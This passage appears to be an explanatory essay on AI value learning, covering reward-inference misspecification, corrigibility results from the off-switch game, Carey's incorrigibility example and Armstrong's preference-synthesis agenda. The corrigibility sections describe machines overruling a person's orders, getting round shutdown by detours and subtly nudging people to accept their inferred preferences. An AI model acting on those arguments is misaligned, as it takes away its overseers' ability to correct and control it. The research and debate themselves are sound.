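Take again the learner that uses the cake formula with β = 1 and no habit term, and that starts with even odds between Δ = +1 and Δ = −1. Each cake multiplies the odds for "wants cake" by e and each fruit divides them by e, so after 15 cakes and 5 fruits they are

e¹⁵ / e⁵ = e¹⁰,

or about 22,000 to 1. The learner ends up there even if the person would rather have fruit and keeps losing a fight against the habit of taking whatever is in front.

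If the designers add the fruit-lover with a habit of strength 2 to the list of possibilities, the odds between that person and the cake-lover never change, so the learner may never find out which of the two it is observing. Without the habit term, the learner becomes sure of an answer that may be wrong.

As a middle course, the designers could assume that one fruit-lover in ten has the habit. Twenty evenings are enough to rule out fruit-lovers without it, so the odds for cake climb to 10 to 1 and then stop. The designers' guess about how common the habit is sets that ceiling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a similar limit for robots that assume people act as if they were alone. If every action that is best for the person's real goal is also best for some other goal, seeing one action can't make the robot certain of the real goal.

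Every model of humans leaves something out, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in what the learner infers people want. Two groups studied this between 2022 and 2024 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### When the damage stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares a person's real policy with the policy that the learner assumes. The learner picks the reward parameter θ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed policy. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount, in nats, by which the log-probability of the person's actions is higher under the real policy than under the assumed one. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the real one.

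Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong human model can badly mislead the learner. For any setting with continuous actions, any data and any assumed policy, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the assumed policy by as little as we like, but about whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person based on the data the learner sees. Suppose the learner watches someone cut one large slice of cake and weighs it to twelve decimal places. Suppose also that people who hardly want cake are a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to cut a slice of exactly that weight. That weight is normally so rare that this quirk affects only about one slice in a thousand, so the formula still predicts these people well. But the slice is very strong evidence that the person hardly wants cake, and a learner that doesn't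 know about the quirk will conclude that the person wants it a lot.

Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived, since the quirk has to sit exactly on the observed action. Their second theorem excludes them with a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of an action's probability and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c, which means it has at most one peak and no flat stretches. Under that condition,

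average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound. They argue that the condition is natural in many cases. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

The theorem measures the error in the human model at the person's *real* θ, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. A fruit-lover with the habit takes cake 73% of the time, but the formula without a habit term gives a fruit-lover only 27%. The divergence is

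0.73 × ln(0.73/0.27) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ 0.46 nats.

If Δ lies between −1 and 1, c is at most 0.2, so the bound on the squared error is at least 4.6. The largest squared error possible in that range is 4, which is the error the learner makes when it infers +1 instead of −1, so the theorem holds but rules nothing out. No one would notice the problem from the learner's predictions, because Δ = +1 with no habit predicts the 73% exactly. To check that a human model is good in the sense this theorem needs, designers must already know what some people want.

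The experiments are more encouraging. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid containing lava to reach a goal, and the learner had to infer how much they valued the goal. Some of these people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In another set, the learner watched the video game Lunar Lander and had to infer where the landing pad was. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the real human. Then they moved the learner's human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot toward the imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and a small error in the model never produced a very wrong answer.

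In each of these tests, though, the learner estimates only a single number, which leaves little room for a quite different goal to explain the same flight.

### When nearly identical behaviour comes from opposite wants

Suppose somebody prefers fruit to cake by only 0.05 and has a weak habit, of strength 0.1, that pulls them toward cake. A learner without a habit term infers that they prefer cake by 0.05. The squared error is only 0.01, but a machine that acts on this inference brings the wrong dessert every time.

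Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore reject squared distance in favor of a measure based on how two reward functions rank policies. It removes the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking, scales what remains to a standard length, and takes the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the reverse ranking. Almost all pairs of reward functions lie near 0.5, which means their rankings are mostly unrelated. The inferred preference for cake is at distance 1 from the real preference for fruit.

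Someone who barely prefers fruit loses little by getting cake, and Skalse and Abate agree that tiny rewards aren't very worrying by themselves. But they prove that the problem remains when all reward functions have the same overall size. For example, one person might value cake at 10.05 and fruit at 10, while another values cake at 10 and fruit at 10.05. Their preferences are opposite, but they behave almost identically because the two rewards are large and nearly equal. Such pairs exist in every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model. A slight error in the observed behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference. A single wrong choice loses this person only 0.05 in reward, but the loss multiplies if a machine acts on the wrong preference for years or on behalf of millions of people.

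Their result about discounting is stranger. Most human models include a discount factor, and published estimates of how much people discount later rewards vary widely. Suppose a person walking home can go straight there or go through a bakery. This person's discount factor is 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. Start with any reward function and make a second one by adding 0.98x for walking into the bakery and subtracting x for walking out one step later. For the person these changes cancel:

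0.98x − 0.98 × x = 0.

The person behaves the same way with either reward function, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. A machine that plans with 0.99 gets a different sum:

0.98x − 0.99 × x = −0.01x.

With x = 1,000, the bakery route is worth 10 points less under the second reward function than under the first, which could easily change the machine's advice. Skalse and Abate prove that such a pair of reward functions exists whenever actions affect what happens next, however small the error in the discount factor. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about where the person's actions lead.

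Some errors are less dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out which ones the standard models tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates any wrong value of β and still ranks all policies correctly. If designers only need the learner to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann model also tolerates every bias that leaves the best action the most likely one. In that case, a fruit-lover's habit does no harm as long as they still take fruit more than half the time.

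### Why the two groups disagree

Both sets of theorems are correct, and the bakery example shows why they are compatible. Strong log-concavity requires every change in θ to affect how well the learner's model explains the data. Adding 0.98x at the door and subtracting x on the way out changes the reward function but not the behaviour. So a learner that considers every possible reward function violates the condition in Hong and colleagues' second theorem, even with a perfect human model. A learner that has to infer only the position of a landing pad may meet the condition easily.

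Hong and colleagues also assume that a single best-fitting θ exists, which they call a strong assumption but treat as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate answer that this assumption fails in most real cases.

Hong and colleagues have a bound for errors in the discount factor too, and for patient people it is very weak. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the error in the human model is at most

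(2 × 2 × 1 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01) = 200 nats.

Tossing a coin to guess which of two desserts someone will choose loses only 0.69 nats per choice, so a limit of 200 has no practical effect. The simulated short-sighted people caused far less trouble than this limit allows.

The groups also count failures differently. Hong and colleagues average over the data that a person is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if there is a single bad pair of reward functions, even if nobody has ever had such wants. For example, it is hard to imagine someone who gains 980 points by entering a bakery and loses 1,000 by leaving it. They accept that designers might exclude odd cases by limiting the reward functions that the learner considers, as long as the real one is still included. This would add another normative assumption, though an easy one to defend.

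The pessimistic theorems matter most for learners with very flexible reward functions, such as large neural networks, unless training happens to favour ones that describe plausible human wants. They matter less for a learner with a few well-chosen parameters, but such a learner is more likely to leave out something the person cares about.

### Wrong about the options

A learner can describe quite accurately how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing between. If the fruit is in a drawer that the cake-eater never opens, seven evenings of eating cake are no evidence that they prefer cake to fruit. But a learner that assumes they saw both will end the week with odds of about 1,100 to 1 that they prefer cake.

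*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys those. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper prefers bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In their simulations, these mistakes usually didn't change what the robot did. They also proved that the mistakes cancel out on average if the robot is as likely to list too many options as too few, and the person would choose the same thing either way. The worst results came when the robot's list included the best option, the person's didn't, and the person had other options that the robot had missed. In a test of a realistic bias, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so they considered only routes that ended there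 and chose one that ran through lava. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it learned a badly wrong reward. With the most extreme mistakes of this kind, a robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants.

### Should designers impose the bias or let the learner find it?

Adding a specific bias to the human model can make things worse if it's the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it's due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because that estimate was too low. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

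So Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts how a person would move. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around small grids: a perfect planner, five planners with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and noisier versions of all six. They then had a machine plan perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned.

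| How the learner modelled the person | Reward earned, average over all twelve | Moves predicted correctly on new maps (perfect planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
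| Learned both together with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner that was free to find any planner predicted people best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Starting by assuming that people plan well raised the reward from 2.6% to 86.4%, although it made the predictions worse.

When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural planner with an exact calculation, the reward earned from watching a perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the network's imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That seems too harsh on their own method, because a perfect planner is someone the exact calculation fits well. Over all twelve kinds of people, the exact calculation averaged 71.9%, below both of the successful learned versions, and it fell to 8.7% for a person who was merely noisy.

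They recommended a middle ground between learning human biases and assuming them. Laidlaw and colleagues later succeeded in Minecraft with human models that mixed imitation and planning, which supports this recommendation. A bias can also help a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steps away from a hole whichever reward they prefer, so the step reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so the learner learns more from the optimist.

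Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, using a robot car that needed to predict a human driver. Trucks blocked the robot's lane and the lane to its right. Its best move was to merge left in front of the person's car, which would work only if the person made room. One version of the robot used an agent-level model, in which the driver wants to make progress, avoid collisions and stay in lane. Another used a neural network that predicted the driver's movements without modeling what the driver wanted. Both began with data from a person driving alone.

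The robot with the agent-level model merged successfully from the start. Because the model included the person's wish to avoid collisions, the robot predicted that the person would slow down, even though nobody in the data had needed to. The robot with the neural network waited for the person to pass. Letting it collect its own experience didn't help, because it never tried to merge, so it never saw anyone make room. It caught up only when the researchers supplied data from ideal driving, and it needed about ten times as much data.

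Swamy and colleagues then made the agent-level model wrong in eight ways. They simulated drivers who had blind spots, panicked, looked only one step ahead or aggressively tried to stay in front. The robot with the wrong model usually did at least as well as the one with the neural network, but partly by luck. It merged because it predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they really did. Merging was the right move in the long run, but the robot could plan only a few steps ahead and would not have merged if its prediction had been correct. Swamy and colleagues expect a neural network with enough of the right data to do better in general.

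All the drivers were simulated, and the robot pursued its own reward rather than trying to learn theirs. In value learning, a mistake about what people want is much less likely to cancel a fault in the planner, and designers would have trouble noticing if it did.

### Losing the reason to accept correction

When the person says, "No cake tonight," the learner with no habit term gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that they prefer cake. If it treats the refusal as one more choice of fruit, its odds fall to about 8,100 to 1, so it concludes that the refusal was a slip and brings the cake. Its odds would favor fruit only after eleven refusals in a row. The learner whose designers allowed for a habit in one fruit-lover in ten starts at 10 to 1 for cake and favors fruit after three refusals, as long as it assumes that the habit affects what people reach for and not what they say.

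In the off-switch game, a robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want and their decisions are informative. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how long this deference lasts when the robot learns from a person's orders (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

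Disobeying some orders is good for the person if the robot's model is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. For example, a model that includes taste but not health can't explain why someone who loves cake would refuse it, so the robot would see the refusal as an error. A robot whose model had irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still outperformed the one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward models with too many features.

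A learner might also lose features it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves to do better on a narrow measure. Such a system may discard the distinctions it needs to represent consent, deception or harm, because they add nothing to its score. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This process is close to mechanistic re-description, though the paper doesn't claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

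Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. The person knows what the risky action is worth and can give the robot orders. In 10% of games, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, while the most anyone can gain is 2.

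Letting the person order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. The earlier theorems about deference don't apply, since they assume the robot draws correct conclusions about what the person wants. Carey notes that an error in the robot's starting beliefs can cause the same problem.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the fix fails if the faulty robot can take a detour on which nobody can give the shutdown order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the working version shut down. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour lowers its reward, but fails if the detour raises its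 reward even slightly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, has a broader objection to assistance games, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Designers may hope a machine will accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. LessWrong's *updated deference* explains that the machine can usually do better by first learning what it can from observing people. Once it has nothing more to learn, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

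Milli and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, had in effect accepted the first half of this objection five years earlier. A machine that has learned what people want should stop following mistaken orders, and one that never does can't improve on human judgement. They also look forward to robots that decide intelligently when to obey. On this view, full updating is harmless if the machine's set of possible rewards includes the real one. The paperclip machine's set doesn't include it, so learning more about colours won't help.

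The disagreement is then about whether designers can make the set broad enough. Carey doubts they can, because the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code that makes the machine shut down on command, though his own examples show how a machine might get around it.

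Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot test its own model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first order. A robot that uses their simplest inference method, which picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, should almost always obey a first order. If the robot often would have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature that people care about, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

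Carey replies that a machine protected against some kinds of error is still exposed to the rest, and this test would miss the cake-eater's habit. With only two desserts, a simple preference explains any single order, so the learner would pass the test and then overrule the person.

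## Can a person's preferences be assembled from the person's own mental models?

A learner that only observes choices can't tell whether the cake-eater acts from habit or from a liking for cake, but the two presumably look different inside the cake-eater's head. In 2019 Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what people want, published a research agenda that starts from this internal difference. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results into a utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong gave this route to safe AI a little over a 10% chance of success,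 and put the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%.

### Small comparisons inside the head

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a mental comparison of two situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone looks down a dark alley and imagines being mugged there. The cake-eater imagines two plates that are equally easy to reach and finds the one with cake nicer. Each comparison has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels about it.

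The theorem about planners and rewards doesn't apply here, because it only covers evidence from behaviour. When the cake-lover and the fruit-lover with a habit imagine the two plates, each finds a different plate more appealing, and a machine that could read these mental pictures could tell them apart.

Armstrong calls this definition a normative assumption, meaning that designers choose to count these features of the brain as preferences and no fact about the world compels them to. Someone who thinks people's real wants are the ones they act on could study the same brain and disagree. The definition also conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that minds consist in what they do, because it allows two people who behave identically to want different things.

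Access to a person's brain isn't enough to identify their preferences. Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of an algorithm. Black-box knowledge covers everything that goes in and comes out, white-box knowledge adds the code but with meaningless names for its parts, and structured white-box knowledge adds labels that show which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. A perfect brain scan would provide only the code, and the definition of partial preferences is an attempt to supply the labels. A commenter asked what happens if "preferences" only describes how observers interpret a whole system, and no part of the system corresponds to them. The agenda can work without a single store of wants, since it needs only many small comparisons, but it would have no preferences to collect if brains don't contain those either.

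### Working out what the pictures are about

The machine must also find out what a pattern in the brain stands for, a problem philosophers call symbol grounding. Armstrong treats this as a prediction problem. If some pattern of activity in the cake-eater's brain is strong when their blood pressure is normal, stairs feel easy and the doctor has good news, and weak otherwise, a machine that can predict those facts from the pattern has reason to label the pattern "healthy". It doesn't have to decide which of the facts the word means, because in ordinary life they go together. Armstrong calls such a cluster a web of connotations.

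With so many neurons to search, the machine could also find a contrived combination that happens to track the price of copper. Armstrong recognises this as a form of overfitting and says the method needs a careful definition of which internal variables count, but he doesn't supply one.

The machine also has its own symbols. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner points out that it must translate the cake-eater's "healthy" into its own ontology, which seems to require that it already have a trustworthy grasp of the intentional stance. A learner that had replaced stairs and doctors with molecules would no longer have the outside variables that gave the pattern its meaning. So Armstrong's method protects against misreading behaviour, but it could still fail if the learner redescribes the world in mechanistic terms.

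### Questions that don't change the answer

At any moment a person has only a few comparisons in mind. To get the rest, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about imagined situations. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes the method as a minimum extrapolation. The questions are about what a person would think on first meeting a new problem, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, not what they would think if they were wiser.

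The questions have to be short because questioning can create preferences that weren't there before. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) uses the example of someone's attitude to a violin, where a real questioner could ask one or two things before the attitude shifted and tainted the later answers. The definition therefore refers to answers the person *would* give in many separate conversations, nearly all of which never happen, so the machine has to estimate the answers. A commenter wondered whether the first answer might be the tainted one, which is a fair doubt because people often reconsider their first reactions. By favouring first reactions, the agenda gives a person's judgement before reflection more weight than their judgement after it.

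Armstrong adds restrictions to stop the machine from steering the interview. A wish such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it" would let a persuasive machine give a person almost any preference, so the procedure accepts conditional wishes only when a small amount of information can meet the condition. It also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.

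The process removes a person's false beliefs but keeps their bad values. If somebody wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the machine records the wishes for happiness and respect, and advises against the date if the expectation is wrong. But Armstrong says that a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted.

### The cake-eater's utility function

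Suppose the machine collects three answers from the cake-eater, with weights invented for this example. The first is that cake is nicer than fruit. Its weight averages 10 and varies with hunger, with a standard deviation of 2. The second is that being healthy is better than being unhealthy, with a steady weight of 4. The third is that the cake-eater would like to be ruled less by cravings, with a steady weight of 6.

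The cake-eater compared one slice with one apple, but the machine needs a value for every possible pattern of desserts. Armstrong leaves this step to machine learning, which should group similar preferences and extend them smoothly. Say it concludes that each extra cake in a week gives less pleasure than the one before and does more harm. If x is the share of evenings with cake, a simple function with those properties is

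U(x) = w(cake) × (2x − x²) − w(health) × x²,

which is highest when

x = w(cake) / [w(cake) + w(health)].

Armstrong thinks most conflicts between preferences allow some compromise and that a weighted sum will find it. With weights of 10 and 4, the best share is 10/14, or five evenings a week, which is about what the cake-eater does already.

The wish to be ruled less by cravings is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. The procedure uses this wish to change the weight of the preference it concerns, rather than adding it to the sum as a fondness for fruit. If the machine classes the liking for cake as a craving, the weight of that liking falls from 10 to 4, and the best share becomes 4/8, or cake every other evening.

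People can also have views about the procedure itself. *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example of the whole scheme, includes a wish to subtract from each weight the standard deviation of the answers behind it, so that unsteady preferences count for less. This lowers the cake-eater's weight for cake by a further 2. The more weight the designers give to the standard procedure, the less such a wish changes the result. If the wish and the standard procedure count equally, the machine can average the two results.

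| What the machine takes into account | Weight of cake | Weight of health | Best share of evenings with cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for cake and wish for health | 10 | 4 | 5 in 7 |
| Also the wish to be ruled less by cravings | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Also a full deduction for unsteady answers | 2 | 4 | 1 in 3 |
| Average of the last two versions | 3 | 4 | 3 in 7 |

All four rows come from the same person on the same day. Armstrong admits that the procedure leaves many such decisions open and hopes they won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disasters. That seems reasonable for desserts, but less so when one version of the function would make a large and permanent change to somebody's life and another wouldn't.

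Preferences about what sort of person to be may need to be combined differently from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, for example, differs from wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong finds such identity preferences more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum. Suppose the cake-eater wants to be a good parent and a loyal friend. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but the minimum is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the machine can't make up for a ruined friendship by making the cake-eater an ever better parent.

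Armstrong knows that human preferences are nothing like a utility function. He aims for one anyway because utility functions tend to stay stable when an agent modifies itself and are easy to move from one agent to another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that some values can't be measured against each other, which remains a problem for this step. Armstrong's example of a compromise is an altruist with murderous urges who does charity work and plays violent online games. The example shows how one person can accommodate opposed desires, but it doesn't establish how much each should count relative to the other, which a weighted sum requires.

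### What the toy model showed

The toy model is the agenda's most complete test, and Armstrong worked it out on paper. A robot stands in a room for 1,000 time steps and sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong looked in the machine learning literature for a suitable agent but found none that was transparent enough, so he invented the robot's preferences. He also assumed that machine learning would correctly filter out trivial differences in how questions about those preferences were asked.

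Even so, some results were surprising. The robot thought it bad for any object to move along the belt, and it preferred rubes on the floor to rubes on the belt. For bleggs it had no preference between floor and belt. With nothing to connect the two categories, the procedure gave them the same average value, so a blegg was worth more at some positions on the belt than on the floor, which goes against common sense. The robot also had a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, and this happened to remove these odd values. The meta-preference was weak, but the belt preferences had low weights too, so it removed them completely, along with some fairly large rewards that the procedure had built from them.

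Armstrong took the example as a sign that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. A commenter saw a problem in the survey answers used to learn those preferences. When some things matter thousands of times more than others, people can't keep their answers on a consistent scale, and they don't notice the inconsistency. A model of humans built from those answers would contain the same error, so the commenter wanted a model that also learns about such failings from other evidence.

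### Would a large model do better without the hand-made parts?

Steiner mainly objects that people designed too much of the scheme. Researchers in image recognition spent years on hand-made features and reasoning steps a person could follow, and then much larger networks with almost none of these did better. Steiner likes Armstrong's outline more than most proposals, but would drop some of its detail and rely more on large models and computing power. An engineer learns how water, steel and concrete behave before designing a dam, and Steiner thinks researchers don't yet have the equivalent knowledge for value learning.

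A commenter raised a similar objection to a shorter version of the agenda. Armstrong had argued that people understand each other by instinct and can't easily explain how, so designers would have to build this ability into a machine deliberately. The commenter replied that people also recognise cats by instinct and can't easily explain how, yet general methods beat specialised ones at that task. Armstrong was willing to believe that these methods might work here too, given the right training data, but he said that they wouldn't remove the problem that preferences are underdefined.

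Later evidence supports both parts of that answer. In Liu, Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences much as human judges did, although nobody had built in a theory of mind by hand. But a machine that agrees with human judges about what the cake-eater likes still has no rule for what to do when that liking conflicts with the cake-eater's wish to be less ruled by cravings. The hand-made part of Armstrong's scheme mostly addresses how to handle such conflicts.

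Steiner's own comments below the essay strengthen Armstrong's position. Steiner discusses dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and makes it better at recognising new images. Dropout works because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and people already knew that the boundaries between kinds of image are usually smooth. Steiner concludes that data never fully determine how to generalise from them, and that the information that picks out human values from the possible generalisations has to come from people "doing hard, complicated work". Researchers would still have to do that work even if they put it into a training procedure instead of a list of modules.

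### Unfamiliar cases

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that machine learning could turn partial preferences into complete ones. Dai's example was a preference for positive conscious experiences. To extend this preference to all possible worlds, a machine would have to decide whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having such experiences. Dai couldn't do this and didn't see how standard techniques could. People try to make progress on such questions by doing philosophy, so Dai proposed working out what that involves and teaching it to a machine.

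Armstrong replied that the difficulty lies in symbol grounding, not in the later step of generalising, and agreed that machine learning can't yet solve it. But the problem is no easier at that earlier stage, because webs of connotations are coherent within normal human experience, and Dai's case lies outside it.

*Full toy model for preference learning* shows the same problem on a small scale. When purple cubes and purple eggs arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a partial rube with a smaller reward, or use the two spare bins for in-between objects. All three rules fit the robot's earlier preferences. Armstrong writes that the choice will depend on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. How the robot treats a purple icosahedron depends on whether it pays more attention to sharp edges or to overall roundness.

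For stranger cases, Armstrong recommends caution. If glowing, floating or living objects appear on the belt, a robot that might lose reward by mishandling them has reason to press a button that stops them from coming. Similarly, the cake-eater's machine would give a slightly negative value to situations in which the cake-eater's concepts stop working, unless other considerations outweighed it. This seems sensible when such a button exists. For when it doesn't, *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes two options, both with drawbacks. The machine could use the preferences the person would have after arriving in the new situation, but these are many steps away from the present ones, and the machine could influence them on the way. Or it could use the person's current preferences, which may be wrong for the new situation and leave the person railing against their earlier self.

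### Trusting people's views about their own wants

The scheme also relies on people to reason well about their own preferences. Steiner writes that people often say things about such reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, and that adding layers of this reasoning makes an untrusted machine less trustworthy. The procedure needs these layers because it asks the person separate questions, and the person answers each one without remembering the others. Steiner would prefer a machine that keeps the answers consistent by using one explicit model of the person.

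The danger is that one emphatic statement can cancel a pleasure the cake-eater enjoys most days of the week. After reading a diet book, the cake-eater might declare, with a weight of 12, that cravings shouldn't count at all. Weights can't fall below zero, so the liking for cake drops from 10 to zero, and the best share of evenings with cake is also zero.

Armstrong's agenda has several defences against this. A meta-preference may only affect preferences below it in a fixed order, so none can increase its own weight. People may ask for simple preferences to count for more, but they can't demand that the final function be simple. The procedure includes very general wishes as well as local ones, so a strong wish that nobody be killed should count against any combination that leads to killing. Finally, the designers can check the result against their own criteria, or let a last judge veto it.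 These defences are better suited to preventing catastrophes than ordinary mistakes, such as a life without cake, which would pass every check.

Armstrong also argues that even a crude approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. A machine might consider ending all meaningful contact between people because such contact can be painful, but a very intelligent machine would recognize, as anyone can, that most people would hate the result. A commenter asked how the machine's intelligence could help if the procedure for assembling preferences was separate from the machine. Armstrong answered that the designers would give the machine the ideal definition and some valid ways of approximating it. The argument holds only if the machine is already trying to follow that definition, which is a large part of what the agenda was supposed to achieve.

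Even if everything else works, Armstrong expects nearly everyone to object, to some degree, when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving people in constructing the function that represents their preferences, and adds that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the machine to nudge the person subtly towards accepting it. A commenter objected that a person who discovered this would trust the machine less and rebel more, and proposed letting people change the function whenever they liked. The commenter's position is stronger, because a person's disagreement is the most useful sign that the machine's account of them is wrong, and that sign is lost if the machine can adjust people until they agree.

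### Reading a decision algorithm off a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also starts from what happens inside people's heads, but it describes the whole brain at once instead of collecting separate comparisons. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. It then tries to define in working code what those people ultimately value.

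The program first matches each brain to a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. The algorithm's steps must correspond one to one with the causal steps in the brain. Many algorithms might pass that test, so Ku adds further criteria. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the algorithm should compress the description of how the brain moves from state to state, have consistent probabilities, choose sensible means to its ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible. For the cake-eater, one brain state might be interpreted as the belief that there is cake in the fridge, another as a desire for cake, and a third as a higher-order wish to be influenced less by cravings.

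Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs are short, so a preference for compression wouldn't exclude them by itself. Matching the algorithm to the brain's causal steps does more to exclude them. The fully rational pair, for example, would fit only a brain that looked up its next action in a table of rewards. Ku's preference for algorithms that make the person reasonably rational, which philosophers call charity, counts against the anti-rational pair. Charity is also a normative assumption, which the designers fix in advance.

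The program fixes the meaning of the brain's symbols starting with sense data. Each piece of sense data refers to its own occurrence, and every other symbol gets its meaning from logical and causal combinations of these. To find out what a person should value, the program simulates every way the person could develop and combines the resulting utility functions. A future self counts for more if it is likely, if it is still recognisably the same agent, and if it came about in ways that meet the person's own standards for deciding.

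Suppose the cake-eater has only three possible futures. In one, they reflect and come to prefer fruit by 2. In another, they make peace with cake and prefer it by 1. In the last, advertisements win them over and they prefer cake by 3. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a weighted average gives

0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6,

a slight preference for fruit. This is far more ambitious than a one-step hypothetical. Armstrong deliberately avoids long idealised reflection because people who think for a very long time may drift somewhere arbitrary. Ku accepts long reflection and relies on the weights to discount the drift.

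In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, a participant worried about building in such strong assumptions about ethics. The participant thought that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are caught up in, and asked what the program would do with people who want to freeze their views against further reflection. Ku agreed that moral views don't follow closely from correct reasoning, describing it as only one influence on them. But if a person's own standards for deciding rule out reconsidering, a program that gives more weight to futures meeting those standards might favour futures in which the person's views stay frozen.

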